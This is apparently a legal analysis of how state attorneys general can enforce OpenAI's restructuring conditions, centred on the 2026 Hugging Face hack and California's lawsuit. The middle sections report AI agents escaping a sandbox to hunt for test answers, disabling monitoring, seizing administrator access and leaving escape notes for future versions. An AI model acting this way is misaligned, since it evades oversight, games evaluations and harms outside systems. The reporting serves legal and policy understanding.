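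In 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had filed both remaining claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, too late. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims.

The deadline was three years, Fortune (2026) reports, so Musk's claims could be too late if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrongdoing before August 2021. Altman had sent him proposed terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement the following March. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk argued that he did not discover the full truth until 2023 because OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden how much it was moving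 out of the nonprofit.

The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's employees should count against him. OpenAI therefore won without the court approving what it did. Musk called the verdict a technicality and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings that have evidence behind them, and Gonzalez Rogers said there was plenty.

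The attorneys general have more time than Musk did. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over misused charitable property, and the state's usual deadline for suing over a written contract is four years. The greater danger is that a judge will be reluctant to disturb arrangements the state has knowingly tolerated for years. An attorney general who doesn't want to sue over a small breach should at least object to it in writing.

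### Lessons from two hospital cases

Attorneys general have gone to court over promises that hospital companies made to win approval for deals. Cases in North Carolina and Rhode Island suggest that the wording of a condition matters at least as much as the size of the breach.

In 2019, HCA Healthcare, a large for-profit hospital chain, bought the nonprofit Mission Health system in Asheville, North Carolina, for about $1.5 billion. Josh Stein, then the state's attorney general, could challenge the sale in court but could not veto it. Like Bonta, he negotiated better terms and agreed not to object. HCA promised to keep certain services, including emergency, trauma and cancer care, for ten years.

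Stein sued in December 2023, after giving HCA notice and a chance to fix the problems. He alleged that Mission Hospital's emergency and cancer care had deteriorated so badly that HCA was no longer providing what it had promised. HCA answered that it still offered every service on the list and that the agreement did not address their quality. More than a year later, the case was still undecided.

OpenAI could easily adapt HCA's defense. It could give the safety committee an approval right, never send it a useful report, and argue that the conditions require only the right. A state could as easily adapt Stein's reply that an emergency room that cannot treat patients in time is not really providing emergency care, but a state that has to argue about what "provide" means has already lost a lot of time.

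Rhode Island had clearer conditions and got a faster result. In 2021 Attorney General Peter Neronha reviewed a change in ownership of Prospect Medical Holdings, a for-profit chain with two hospitals in the state. He had the power to refuse the deal and approved it only on strict financial conditions, including $80 million in escrow. In November 2023 he sued because the hospitals were not paying their suppliers. In June 2024 a judge found that Prospect had violated the conditions and ordered it to pay about $17 million in overdue bills. Prospect filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, which made its remaining promises much harder to enforce.

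An unpaid bill has an amount and a due date, so Neronha did not have to persuade the judge that the hospitals were badly run. OpenAI's duties to publish an annual report and give notice of major changes are similarly easy to check, but its most important safety conditions are closer to HCA's promise to provide emergency care. Even the Rhode Island case took about seven months, during which an AI company might release several models.

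Hospital failures are also easier to see than failures at an AI lab. The attorney general had help discovering the problems at Mission, because patients and doctors complained and federal regulators found in early 2024 that problems there had put patients in immediate jeopardy. When an AI agent misbehaves in a training run, there may be no victim to complain and no government inspector on site.

OpenAI's structure gives the states one advantage that Stein lacked. The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, whereas the nonprofit that sold Mission to HCA could not dismiss HCA's. But HCA had signed the purchase agreement itself, so Stein could sue the business that ran the emergency room. In a case over the California memorandum, Bonta would have to start with the charity and hope that a judge's order to its directors changed what the company's engineers did.

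## The investigations and the California lawsuit of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, after switching off the filters that normally stop them from attacking anyone. The models escaped from the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were apparently looking for the test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

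About 700 AI agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other models, datasets or applications that its customers use. The damage was fairly small for an attack of that size, but it was more worrying that OpenAI had lost control of software able to break into other companies' systems and hadn't noticed.

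OpenAI had no clear duty to warn the attorneys general. According to KQED, the conditions do not require the company to report individual safety incidents, and SB 53's reporting rule excludes the kind of evaluation the company was running.

### Fifteen other states act first

On 3 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, 15 attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman asking OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of evidence (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Bonta and Jennings were not among them. The categories included records of the attack, of any earlier break-ins by OpenAI's models, and of employees' concerns about safeguards. The attorneys general also mentioned a press report that one agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints.

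A preservation letter warns a company that a lawsuit may be coming, so that a judge can later punish it for destroying relevant documents, but it is not a court order. The fifteen attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop testing its models' ability to carry out complex attacks until it could show that it could run such tests safely. They cited no law that would let them forbid the tests, and OpenAI was free to refuse.

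The letter relied on "public reporting", mostly news articles and the two companies' own posts. Its senders had no agreement with OpenAI and no regular meetings with its executives, but they knew enough to make fairly specific demands.

Party politics may explain why California and Delaware did not sign. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* describes the signatories as Republicans from "red" states, and both Bonta and Jennings are Democrats. Bonta may also have thought he had a better way to get answers. He later said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. If that engagement went through the meetings OpenAI had promised in 2025, the conditions at least gave California an early conversation,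 though a company that has just announced an embarrassing security failure would usually talk to its home state's attorney general anyway.

Alabama was the first of these states to do more than send a letter. On 21 August its attorney general, Steve Marshall, opened an investigation into whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). At the same time, he subpoenaed documents and data from one of OpenAI's operating subsidiaries, but the subpoena defined "OpenAI" to include the Foundation (Alabama Attorney General, subpoena, 2026).

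### The California and Delaware subpoenas

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September, 40 days after Alabama's. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes the investigation as covering "incidents" resulting from OpenAI's operations and models, so its scope already extended beyond Hugging Face.

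Delaware's investigation became public a month later. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Jennings's department had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena.

It is unclear which legal power Jennings used. Delaware's consumer fraud law or her general authority to investigate matters of public safety could support a subpoena, and neither depends on OpenAI being controlled by a charity. If she relied instead on her role as the representative of the Foundation's beneficiaries, the investigation would be the first known use of charity powers in response to a safety failure at an AI lab. It would also probably focus on what the Foundation's directors knew about the tests and how they responded, rather than on what OpenAI told its customers.

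Both states could have asked OpenAI's executives for an explanation at the next quarterly meeting, and perhaps they did. But they also sent subpoenas, which suggests they wanted something the meetings could not provide, probably specific documents.

### What California alleges

Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit appears to be the first by a US state over the Hugging Face incident, according to a BBC report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Alabama had demanded documents before California did.

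The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100", placeholders that allow the state to add people or companies later. California has not sued Altman personally, although Florida did in June in a separate case about ChatGPT.

The complaint calls the event "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and "entirely foreseeable", rejecting the idea that it was a freak accident involving "rogue" AI. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively to finish a task. He also alleges that OpenAI put safeguards on the models it released but deliberately left them out or removed them during experiments, while assuring the public that it ran those experiments under strict control and constant oversight.

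The state says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. It blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The complaint also describes attacks on databases of widely used code, public information websites, and foreign government databases that hold health information. In another incident, swarms of agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself.

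Some of the allegations concern events after the Hugging Face hack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The complaint also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

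According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

How serious this is depends on what the incidents were. A "loss of control" could mean that an agent broke into a hospital's records or that it briefly opened a website it was supposed to avoid. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said most of the cases of "misalignment" the company had identified were low in severity and had little or no impact. That may be true, but the state says OpenAI has refused to provide the details needed to check this.

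### The obstruction allegation

Bonta says OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with some public information, its own blog posts, and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders that described certain incidents in general terms. The state says OpenAI would not provide details of all the incidents it knew of.

OpenAI has a possible excuse for part of this. It had only 47 days between the September subpoena and the lawsuit to collect and review technical records about dozens of incidents, and some of those records might reveal unfixed security flaws. The excuse is weaker for a list of incidents, since OpenAI had evidently counted them.

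OpenAI disputes the accusation and says it has been transparent and responsive. A court has not decided who is right.

Obstruction helps explain why Bonta sued when he did, though it is not one of the two legal claims named on the complaint's first page. He could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena, but a lawsuit lets his lawyers demand internal documents and question executives under oath to prepare for trial. If the state's account is accurate, that access may be worth more than the penalties.

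### Unfair competition

To win under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state needs to show only that OpenAI's practices were unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, not all three.

The fraud theory looks easiest to prove. Under this law, "fraudulent" means likely to deceive the public, so the state has to identify what OpenAI said about its testing, show how a reasonable person would have understood it, and show that the facts were different. It does not have to show that OpenAI intended to mislead anyone or find a customer who believed a false statement and lost money. If OpenAI said it watched its tests constantly, records showing that nobody noticed a two-and-a-half-day attack would be powerful evidence.

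OpenAI could respond that phrases such as "robust safeguards" are too vague to be true or false, and that its statements about research were not advertising. California's Supreme Court made the second argument harder in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), when it held that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, even though they were not about the quality of its shoes. Customers might care how OpenAI tests its models, just as Nike's customers might care about factory conditions.

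The gap between 80 incidents and 27 is of limited use to the state, because keeping quiet about an incident is not necessarily deceptive, especially when no law requires disclosure. Bonta's lawyers would have a stronger case with a statement that led people to believe the published list was complete, or that such incidents were rarer than they were.

A claim that the tests were unfair would require the court to look at OpenAI's conduct more broadly. California courts have used several standards for unfairness, one of which weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. OpenAI has a decent argument under that standard, because a lab that never tests a model with its filters off will not find out how dangerous it is and may then release it with inadequate protection. That argument defends running the test, but it does not explain why the test environment had a way out to the internet, or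 why nobody was watching closely enough to see the agents use it.

The "unlawful" part of the statute lets the state treat violations of other laws as violations of this one. California's computer crime law is an obvious candidate, and a legal nonprofit has already sued OpenAI under it. OpenAI calls that lawsuit completely without merit, according to Bot Mutiny. But computer crime laws generally require someone to act knowingly. OpenAI told its models to hack, but it did not tell them to attack Hugging Face, and courts have rarely had to decide whether a company "knows" what its AI agent is doing.

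The state wants each defendant to pay the law's penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be at most $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. Counting each misled user instead would produce a far larger total, so the state has good reason to present the case as mainly about deception.

### Public nuisance

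The second claim, public nuisance, treats OpenAI's testing as a hazard to the public, like a factory that pollutes a town's air. Under California law, a public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state must show that the defendant created the nuisance or helped create it. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials have a nuisance abated, meaning removed or made safe.

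This claim fills a gap in consumer law because it does not require a customer, a sale or a false statement. Similarly, a court can order a factory owner to stop producing smoke even if the owner has been honest about it. If California wins on this claim, attorneys general will have a way to act against dangerous AI experiments at any lab, even one that has promised nothing about safety.

California has won a large nuisance case against manufacturers before. In 2017 a state appeals court largely upheld a ruling against three companies for promoting lead paint for home use when they or their predecessors knew it was dangerous. The companies settled two years later for $305 million. In his complaint, Bonta similarly stresses, repeatedly, what OpenAI knew about its models' behavior.

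But the lead paint was already on the walls of many homes. The Hugging Face attack reached one company's systems and a few other services, so OpenAI can argue that it did not affect a considerable number of people. The state answers that the nuisance is the continuing program of unsafe testing, which puts anyone with an internet connection at risk. At a press conference, Bonta said that AI agents could hack into the power grid or into medical and financial institutions. Judges are usually more cautious about ordering a business to change over possible future harm than over harm that has already happened.

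Courts have also worried about how far nuisance law could reach. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioids, partly because it feared the same reasoning could make almost any manufacturer responsible for almost any social problem. That decision does not bind a California judge, but OpenAI's lawyers will surely cite it.

OpenAI may also argue that nothing is left to abate, because it has announced more isolated test environments, tighter restrictions on internet access and additional monitoring. If those measures work, a judge might see no need for an order. The state can respond that another OpenAI model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI reported the problem with its monitoring in October. These later events are a better argument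 for an order than the original attack, since they suggest that OpenAI's first repairs were not enough.

### What the state wants the court to do

Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices he considers unlawful and abate the nuisance. He also wants OpenAI to pay penalties, return any money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

An order simply to "test safely" would be almost impossible to enforce, so the judge would need to set requirements that someone could check, such as an outside inspection of the test environment before each high-risk experiment, or a report to the state within a few days of an escape. OpenAI's engineers know much more about this than the judge or Bonta's lawyers do, so the court would probably need its own technical expert. Detailed requirements could also go out of date within months.

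Returning profits raises a different problem because the attack itself earned OpenAI nothing. The company was testing the experimental models when they attacked Hugging Face and was not selling them. The state would have to connect the profits to something else, such as subscriptions people bought because they believed OpenAI's safety claims.

Any penalty against the Foundation would come out of charitable assets, which the attorney general is supposed to protect. A penalty against the company would cost the Foundation less, because other stockholders would bear most of it. The state therefore has good reason to concentrate on changing how OpenAI operates, though the penalties are useful as a threat.

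### OpenAI's reply

Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had worked extensively since July to understand and address the problem. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had published a technical report and a separate independent report, notified affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and created a system for identifying and disclosing further incidents.

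OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some basis, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have also said that their models carried out similar attacks. But similar incidents at other labs do not by themselves excuse OpenAI. They might help it show that its precautions were normal for the industry, or they might equally help the state show that everyone in the industry knew what could happen.

OpenAI's disclosures after July are a more substantial defense. A company that voluntarily reports its failures behaves better than one that hides them, and a judge can consider that when setting a penalty. It would be unfortunate if this case led labs to disclose less. The state could reduce that risk by basing its claims on what OpenAI said before the attack and what it withheld from investigators, instead of on its later disclosures.

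Press reports on 17 November mentioned no ruling and no formal answer from OpenAI. A defendant in a California civil case normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so OpenAI's response was not due before mid-December unless the court shortened the deadline. OpenAI may well begin by asking the judge to dismiss the nuisance claim, the more novel of the two.

### Why Bonta did not lead with the 2025 agreement

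The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs summarizing the state's case mention the California memorandum or any charity statute. Charity law could still come in through the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" business practices, if the state argued that the Foundation broke charity law by failing to supervise its business.

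This is a surprising way to sue a charity that signed a safety agreement with the same attorney general a year earlier. Comparing the three possible claims suggests several likely reasons, though these are inferences.

| | Unfair competition | Public nuisance | Breach of the memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the state can sue directly | The Foundation and the company | The Foundation and the company | Mainly the Foundation |
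| What the state must show | A practice that is unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right | A broken promise |
| Money | Up to $2,500 per violation, plus restitution | Possibly the cost of removing the hazard | No set penalty |
| Likely order | Stop the practice | Make the testing safe | Keep the promise |

The most important reason is probably that OpenAI never promised in the memorandum to test its models safely. It promised that a committee would have certain powers and that directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety issues. An escape from a test environment does not by itself break either promise. To prove a breach, the state would need records of private deliberations, and if OpenAI did answer the subpoenas mostly with blog posts, Bonta's lawyers did not have those records.

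It also matters that the company, which is not a party to the memorandum, ran the tests. Both of the claims Bonta chose let him sue the company without going through the Foundation first.

The office's internal organization may have influenced its choice of claims. The incident looked like a cybersecurity and consumer protection case from the start, and lawyers who handle such cases tend to use the statutes they know. Bonta may also have wanted a precedent he could use against other labs, such as Google or Meta. A ruling that dangerous AI testing can be a public nuisance could provide one, but a ruling on the memorandum would apply only to OpenAI.

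A less flattering possibility is that a claim based on the memorandum would have drawn attention to how little it says about testing. In October 2025, the California Department of Justice said the concessions Bonta had secured would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Less than 13 months later, Bonta told a court that OpenAI was consistently putting growth ahead of safety.

The state left the memorandum out of the caption but could add a claim based on it later if documents from the lawsuit show that OpenAI broke one of the conditions.

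### What the conditions contributed

No public evidence shows that either state received any warning through the conditions. OpenAI had not noticed the attack, so it could not report it, but its employees had seen some of the earlier signs. The states might have heard about those signs if the conditions had given them a right to regular reports on safety incidents.

California did learn that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, which the public did not know. However, the complaint presents this as an admission to the attorney general's office, which by then was conducting a formal investigation with subpoenas. Alabama could demand the same information under its consumer law. Crediting the conditions would require evidence that OpenAI gave the number at one of its regular meetings, or that the conditions led OpenAI to give it sooner.

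The evidence also suggests that the memorandum gave California little leverage. OpenAI had reason to stay on good terms with a state that could sue over it, yet Bonta says the company stonewalled him. He then sued under laws that apply to any business. Florida, which had negotiated no conditions with OpenAI, had already included a public nuisance claim in its June lawsuit over ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's maximum. By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbots, according to Boone, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs over risks to consumers' digital security.

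The conditions may be more useful as evidence against the Foundation. A parent organization is not normally liable for everything its subsidiary does, so California will probably have to show that the Foundation took part in the conduct or was responsible for controlling it. Under the memorandum, a committee of the Foundation's board oversees safety practices in model development, so the Foundation would find it hard to argue that it was not responsible for the safety of OpenAI's experiments.

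In a settlement, Bonta could also offer to reduce the penalties if OpenAI accepted a court order that gave the safety committee clear authority over testing and required prompt reports of escapes. OpenAI would then risk contempt of court if it disobeyed, a risk it does not face under the memorandum alone.

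## Keeping the conditions in force over time

The California memorandum has no end date, and neither side can cancel it alone. Its value still depends on the Foundation keeping its special shares, officials wanting to enforce the terms, the company staying solvent, and Congress leaving state law in place.

### If the Foundation gives up its shares

The Foundation controls the company only "so long as" it holds its Class N shares. The California Attorney General's memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide when, "if ever", to give them up. It does not require a minimum price, a supermajority vote or the state's approval.

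If the Foundation gave up the shares, it would lose both its right to choose the company's directors and its veto over changes to the company's mission. The company's directors and stockholders could then try to amend the certificate of incorporation, including the mission-only rule for safety decisions. The safety committee might keep its contractual right to approve releases, but the Foundation could no longer replace company directors who ignored it.

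California might not receive advance notice of a surrender, because surrender is not on the list of changes that require 21 days' notice. The state would argue that giving up the power to choose every director is a change of control, which is on the list, and this is probably the better reading. OpenAI could answer that the memorandum covers surrender in a different paragraph, which requires no notice, and that nobody gains control when a shareholder hands its shares back.

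Delaware's wording is vaguer but may work better here. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings must receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which surely include this one. Her announcement doesn't specify how many days in advance.

If the 21 days do apply, California could use them roughly like this:

| Day | What the attorney general's office could do |
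|---|---|
| 0 | Receive the notice and check that it contains all material facts, since an incomplete notice does not start the clock |
| 1 to 3 | Call in experts, at the Foundation's expense, and ask for the board's minutes, any valuation and any side agreements with investors |
| 3 | Serve formal demands under the Supervision Act on anyone who may not cooperate |
| 17 | Receive the answers, because recipients get at least 14 days |
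| 17 to 21 | Draft a complaint and ask a judge for a temporary order blocking the surrender |

This schedule works only if the office has experts under contract before the notice arrives and knows by the third day what to ask for. A recipient who challenges a demand in court could use up the remaining time. The state would then have to sue with the information it had, or argue that the missing information made the notice incomplete.

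The notice period gives the state time to act but no veto. The memorandum mentions the attorney general's costs of "making the determination", a phrase suited to a law under which the office approves or rejects transactions, but it gives the office no determination to make. The state would have to persuade a judge that the Foundation's directors were breaching their duty to the mission. OpenAI would presumably quote the memorandum's sentence leaving the decision to the directors. The state could reply that the memorandum also requires the directors to act with loyalty and care, and makes no exception for this decision.

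The OpenAI Foundation looks very unlikely to give up control for nothing, since doing so would invite lawsuits from two states. More plausibly, it would trade control for money the company urgently needed, if a large investor or merger partner offered the money on condition that every share carried ordinary voting rights. OpenAI's directors were prepared to give up control to raise money in December 2024, and most of the Foundation's current directors also help run the company that would receive the money.

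The easiest change would be to add any surrender, sale or transfer of Class N shares to the list of events that require notice, and to lengthen the notice period to, say, 90 days. Requiring approval from the directors who serve only on the Foundation's board would help more. The strongest protection would be a rule that the shares can pass only to another charity with the same mission, and only with the attorney general's consent. OpenAI would have good reason to resist giving an elected official a permanent veto over its ownership, but California's attorney general already has such a veto over sales of nonprofit hospitals to for-profit buyers.

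### A stock market listing

The Associated Press reported that when OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, it said it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". In September, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reported the delay alongside growing concern about AI safety.

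By 1 December, OpenAI expected to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a $1.25 trillion valuation. It had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it had hoped. OpenAI will probably go public eventually, because few other sources could supply as much capital as it wants.

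The listing alone would not dilute the Foundation's stake much. Not For Private Gain estimates that the stake was about 22.3% after the March 2026 funding round. Raising $20 billion at the target valuation would reduce it to about 21.9%. If OpenAI then issued new shares equal to 5% of the enlarged company, the stake would fall to about 20.8%. If removing a director takes two-thirds of all votes and each share has one vote, removing one over the Foundation's opposition would then require about 84% of the other shareholders' votes, compared with 86% in March.

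Public ownership might make removal harder, because many small investors never vote, and if more than 16% of the other votes went unused, nobody could reach the threshold. The greater danger is that a listing would make it easy for the Foundation to sell shares. If it sold half of its remaining stake, the required agreement would drop to about 74%.

A listing would also make it much easier to sue over how directors balance profit against the mission. Stockholders would together need $2 million of shares, instead of the $25 billion that the 2% threshold requires at a $1.25 trillion valuation. A few wealthy supporters of AI safety could afford that, as could a few investors who thought the company was too cautious. Delaware's lenient standard for PBC directors makes either kind of lawsuit hard to win.

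If OpenAI goes public, federal securities law would help outsiders check the conditions. A company going public generally has to file its charter, bylaws and material contracts with its registration statement. OpenAI might therefore have to publish the safety committee's contract and the terms of the Foundation's warrant, though it could ask to redact sensitive parts. Investors can sue over materially false statements in these documents. The California memorandum sets no penalty, but OpenAI could owe investors large damages if it falsely told them that the safety committee reviewed every major release.

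Public trading of the shares would also increase the pressure on the committee. Halting a release could cut the company's value by tens of billions of dollars within minutes, and employees would see the effect on their savings. The board needed employees' cooperation in 2023 and did not get it. The mission-only rule forbids directors to consider these losses, but directors would still find it unpleasant to cause them.

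Stock exchanges normally require most of a listed company's directors to be independent, but they exempt companies in which one holder has more than half the voting power for electing directors. The Foundation's Class N shares might qualify OpenAI for this exemption. In that case, the conditions' own requirement that most directors be independent would matter more after the listing than it does now.

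The listing also gives the attorneys general a second chance to bargain. OpenAI would have to tell investors about serious legal threats, and it already faces several. Days after the June filing, 42 state attorneys general were jointly investigating its advertising, use of data and treatment of minors (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). California's November lawsuit added another threat. Before the listing, Bonta and Jennings could offer to settle some disputes in exchange for clearer terms on surrender, testing and share sales. They would lose much of this leverage once the shares began trading.

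### New attorneys general

The attorney general and OpenAI can end the memorandum by agreement, so a successor to Bonta could cancel it with the company without asking a judge or telling the public. It would be easier for a successor to leave it in force and ignore it, because nobody would have to sign anything and the public already knows almost nothing about the required meetings.

This became unlikely for the next four years when Bonta won a second full term on 3 November 2026, with 63.6% of the vote in an early count (Daily Bruin, *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general*, 2026). His opponent, Michael Gates, had briefly worked in the Trump administration's Justice Department (Law360, *Calif. AG Rob Bonta Wins 2nd Term Over Michael Gates*).

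In Delaware, Jennings sought a third four-year term (WHYY, *Delaware election 2026*, 2026). She easily won the Democratic primary (Bouthier, *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General*, 2026), and Democrats then won every statewide office (Baker, *Democrats sweep statewide elected seats; Republicans search for answers*, 2026).

Both terms should therefore last until January 2031, but either official could leave earlier. Bonta himself was appointed in 2021 after his predecessor, Xavier Becerra, left to join President Biden's cabinet. California's term limits prevent Bonta from running again in 2030, so someone else will be responsible for the memorandum within about four years.

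Enforcement does not have to weaken when a new attorney general takes office. North Carolina's lawsuit over Mission Hospital continued after Josh Stein, who filed it as attorney general, became governor. But a pending lawsuit has a judge, deadlines and a public record, so dropping it attracts attention, whereas a new attorney general could cancel a quarterly meeting with OpenAI without anyone outside noticing.

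Claims can also expire if an attorney general waits too long. If OpenAI broke the memorandum in December 2026 and Bonta did nothing, the four-year deadline for a contract claim would normally pass a few weeks before his successor took office. The successor could still sue over misused charitable property, but would have to prove more than a breach of the memorandum.

Having two states involved provides some protection, because OpenAI would gain little if only one attorney general lost interest. But Democrats currently hold both offices and both states want OpenAI's business, so both attorneys general could lose interest at the same time.

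The best protection would be to turn the memorandum into a court order that both sides accept. A later attorney general would then have to ask a judge to end it. Short of that, the two offices could promise to publish any amendment or cancellation. That would make the agreement harder to end quietly, though it would not force a reluctant official to sue.

### What bankruptcy would do

OpenAI spends more than it earns, according to the Associated Press, and a company that depends on new investment can run out of money quickly when investors stop providing it. The reduced funding round is a mild warning of that risk, though OpenAI is not close to bankruptcy if investors are discussing a valuation above $1 trillion.

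American bankruptcy law lets a company sell its property "free and clear" of other people's interests in it. This makes the property more valuable to buyers and leaves more money for creditors. The question for an attorney general is whether conditions on the business count as such interests.

A California bankruptcy judge ruled that Verity Health, a nonprofit chain of six hospitals, could sell two of them free of conditions set by the state's attorney general. In 2015 Kamala Harris, then attorney general, approved a change in who ran the chain on the condition that the hospitals keep certain services for years. Verity filed for bankruptcy in August 2018 and agreed to sell the two hospitals to Santa Clara County for $235 million. Harris's successor, Xavier Becerra, objected that the county had to honor the conditions. The judge, Ernest Robles, ruled that they were an interest in the property,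 which the sale could remove.

Verity then tried to sell its other four hospitals to a for-profit company, Strategic Global Management, for $610 million. This time state law required the attorney general's consent, and Becerra gave it with conditions the buyer had not agreed to accept. Robles sided with Verity again, but the buyer failed to complete the purchase. One of the four hospitals, St. Vincent Medical Center in Los Angeles, closed in January 2020.

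One judge made these rulings, and other courts do not have to follow them. But they show why a bankruptcy judge may be unsympathetic to conditions. If the only buyer rejects the attorney general's terms, those terms can look like a threat to the hospital they were meant to protect.

OpenAI's conditions would be easier to remove than Verity's. Harris's conditions applied to whoever ran the hospitals, so Robles had to decide whether a sale could remove them. The California memorandum binds the Foundation but places no conditions on the models themselves. A buyer could acquire the models, computers and staff in a bankruptcy sale without taking on the conditions, which would then bind only a charity that controlled an empty company. Even without a sale, the court could approve a reorganization that cancelled all the old stock, including the Class N shares, if there was not enough money to repay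 creditors.

Congress gave charities some protection in 2005, when it required bankrupt nonprofits to follow state law in transferring their property. Creditors also cannot force a nonprofit into bankruptcy. These rules protect the Foundation's assets, but they don't protect the company, which is a for-profit business. Verity was itself a nonprofit, so the 2005 rules are not a complete defense even for nonprofits.

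Bankruptcy suspends most lawsuits against a company, but a state can usually continue a case that protects public health or safety, as long as it does not try to collect money. Bonta could probably still seek an order against dangerous testing under public nuisance law. That order would not depend on who owned the Class N shares.

Massachusetts had a different problem with Steward Health Care. In 2010 the private equity firm Cerberus bought six Catholic nonprofit hospitals, which became Steward. Attorney General Martha Coakley required $400 million in capital spending and a promise to keep the hospitals open for at least three years, and her office monitored the company for five. In 2016, soon after the monitoring ended, Steward sold its hospitals' land and buildings to an investment trust for about $1.2 billion and began paying rent on them.

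Steward went bankrupt in May 2024. That August it closed Carney Hospital in Boston, one of the original six, and Nashoba Valley Medical Center, which it had bought later. Coakley's main conditions had expired years earlier, so the bankruptcy did not have to override them. State rules still called for 120 days' notice before a closure, but both hospitals closed about five weeks after Steward announced its plans. The state kept St. Elizabeth's, another of the original six, open by taking the property by eminent domain and giving it to a new operator.

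OpenAI's memorandum has no end date, which is an improvement on Coakley's terms. An owner who dislikes a five-year condition can wait for it to expire, as Steward's experience suggests. But a permanent promise offers little protection if the organization that made it no longer controls the business.

The states could reduce this risk by tying some of the Foundation's rights to the technology itself. Bankruptcy law often lets a licensee of intellectual property keep using it after the owner goes bankrupt. If the Foundation's agreement with the company counted as such a license, the Foundation might keep access to the models for safety research, but it still could not stop a new owner from releasing them. To prevent such a release, the company would have to write the safety committee's approval right into its agreements with major lenders, so that they accept it before a crisis. Lenders would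 probably charge more for such loans.

### How federal law could displace the conditions

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can expressly bar states from regulating a subject, or regulate it so thoroughly that courts infer it left no room for state law. Federal law also overrides a state law if nobody can obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

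A president cannot displace state law merely by opposing it. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. The order also threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The task force began work in January 2026, but it still has to persuade judges that a particular state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

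The order also asked for a bill that would override state AI laws, and the White House published recommendations for one in March. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

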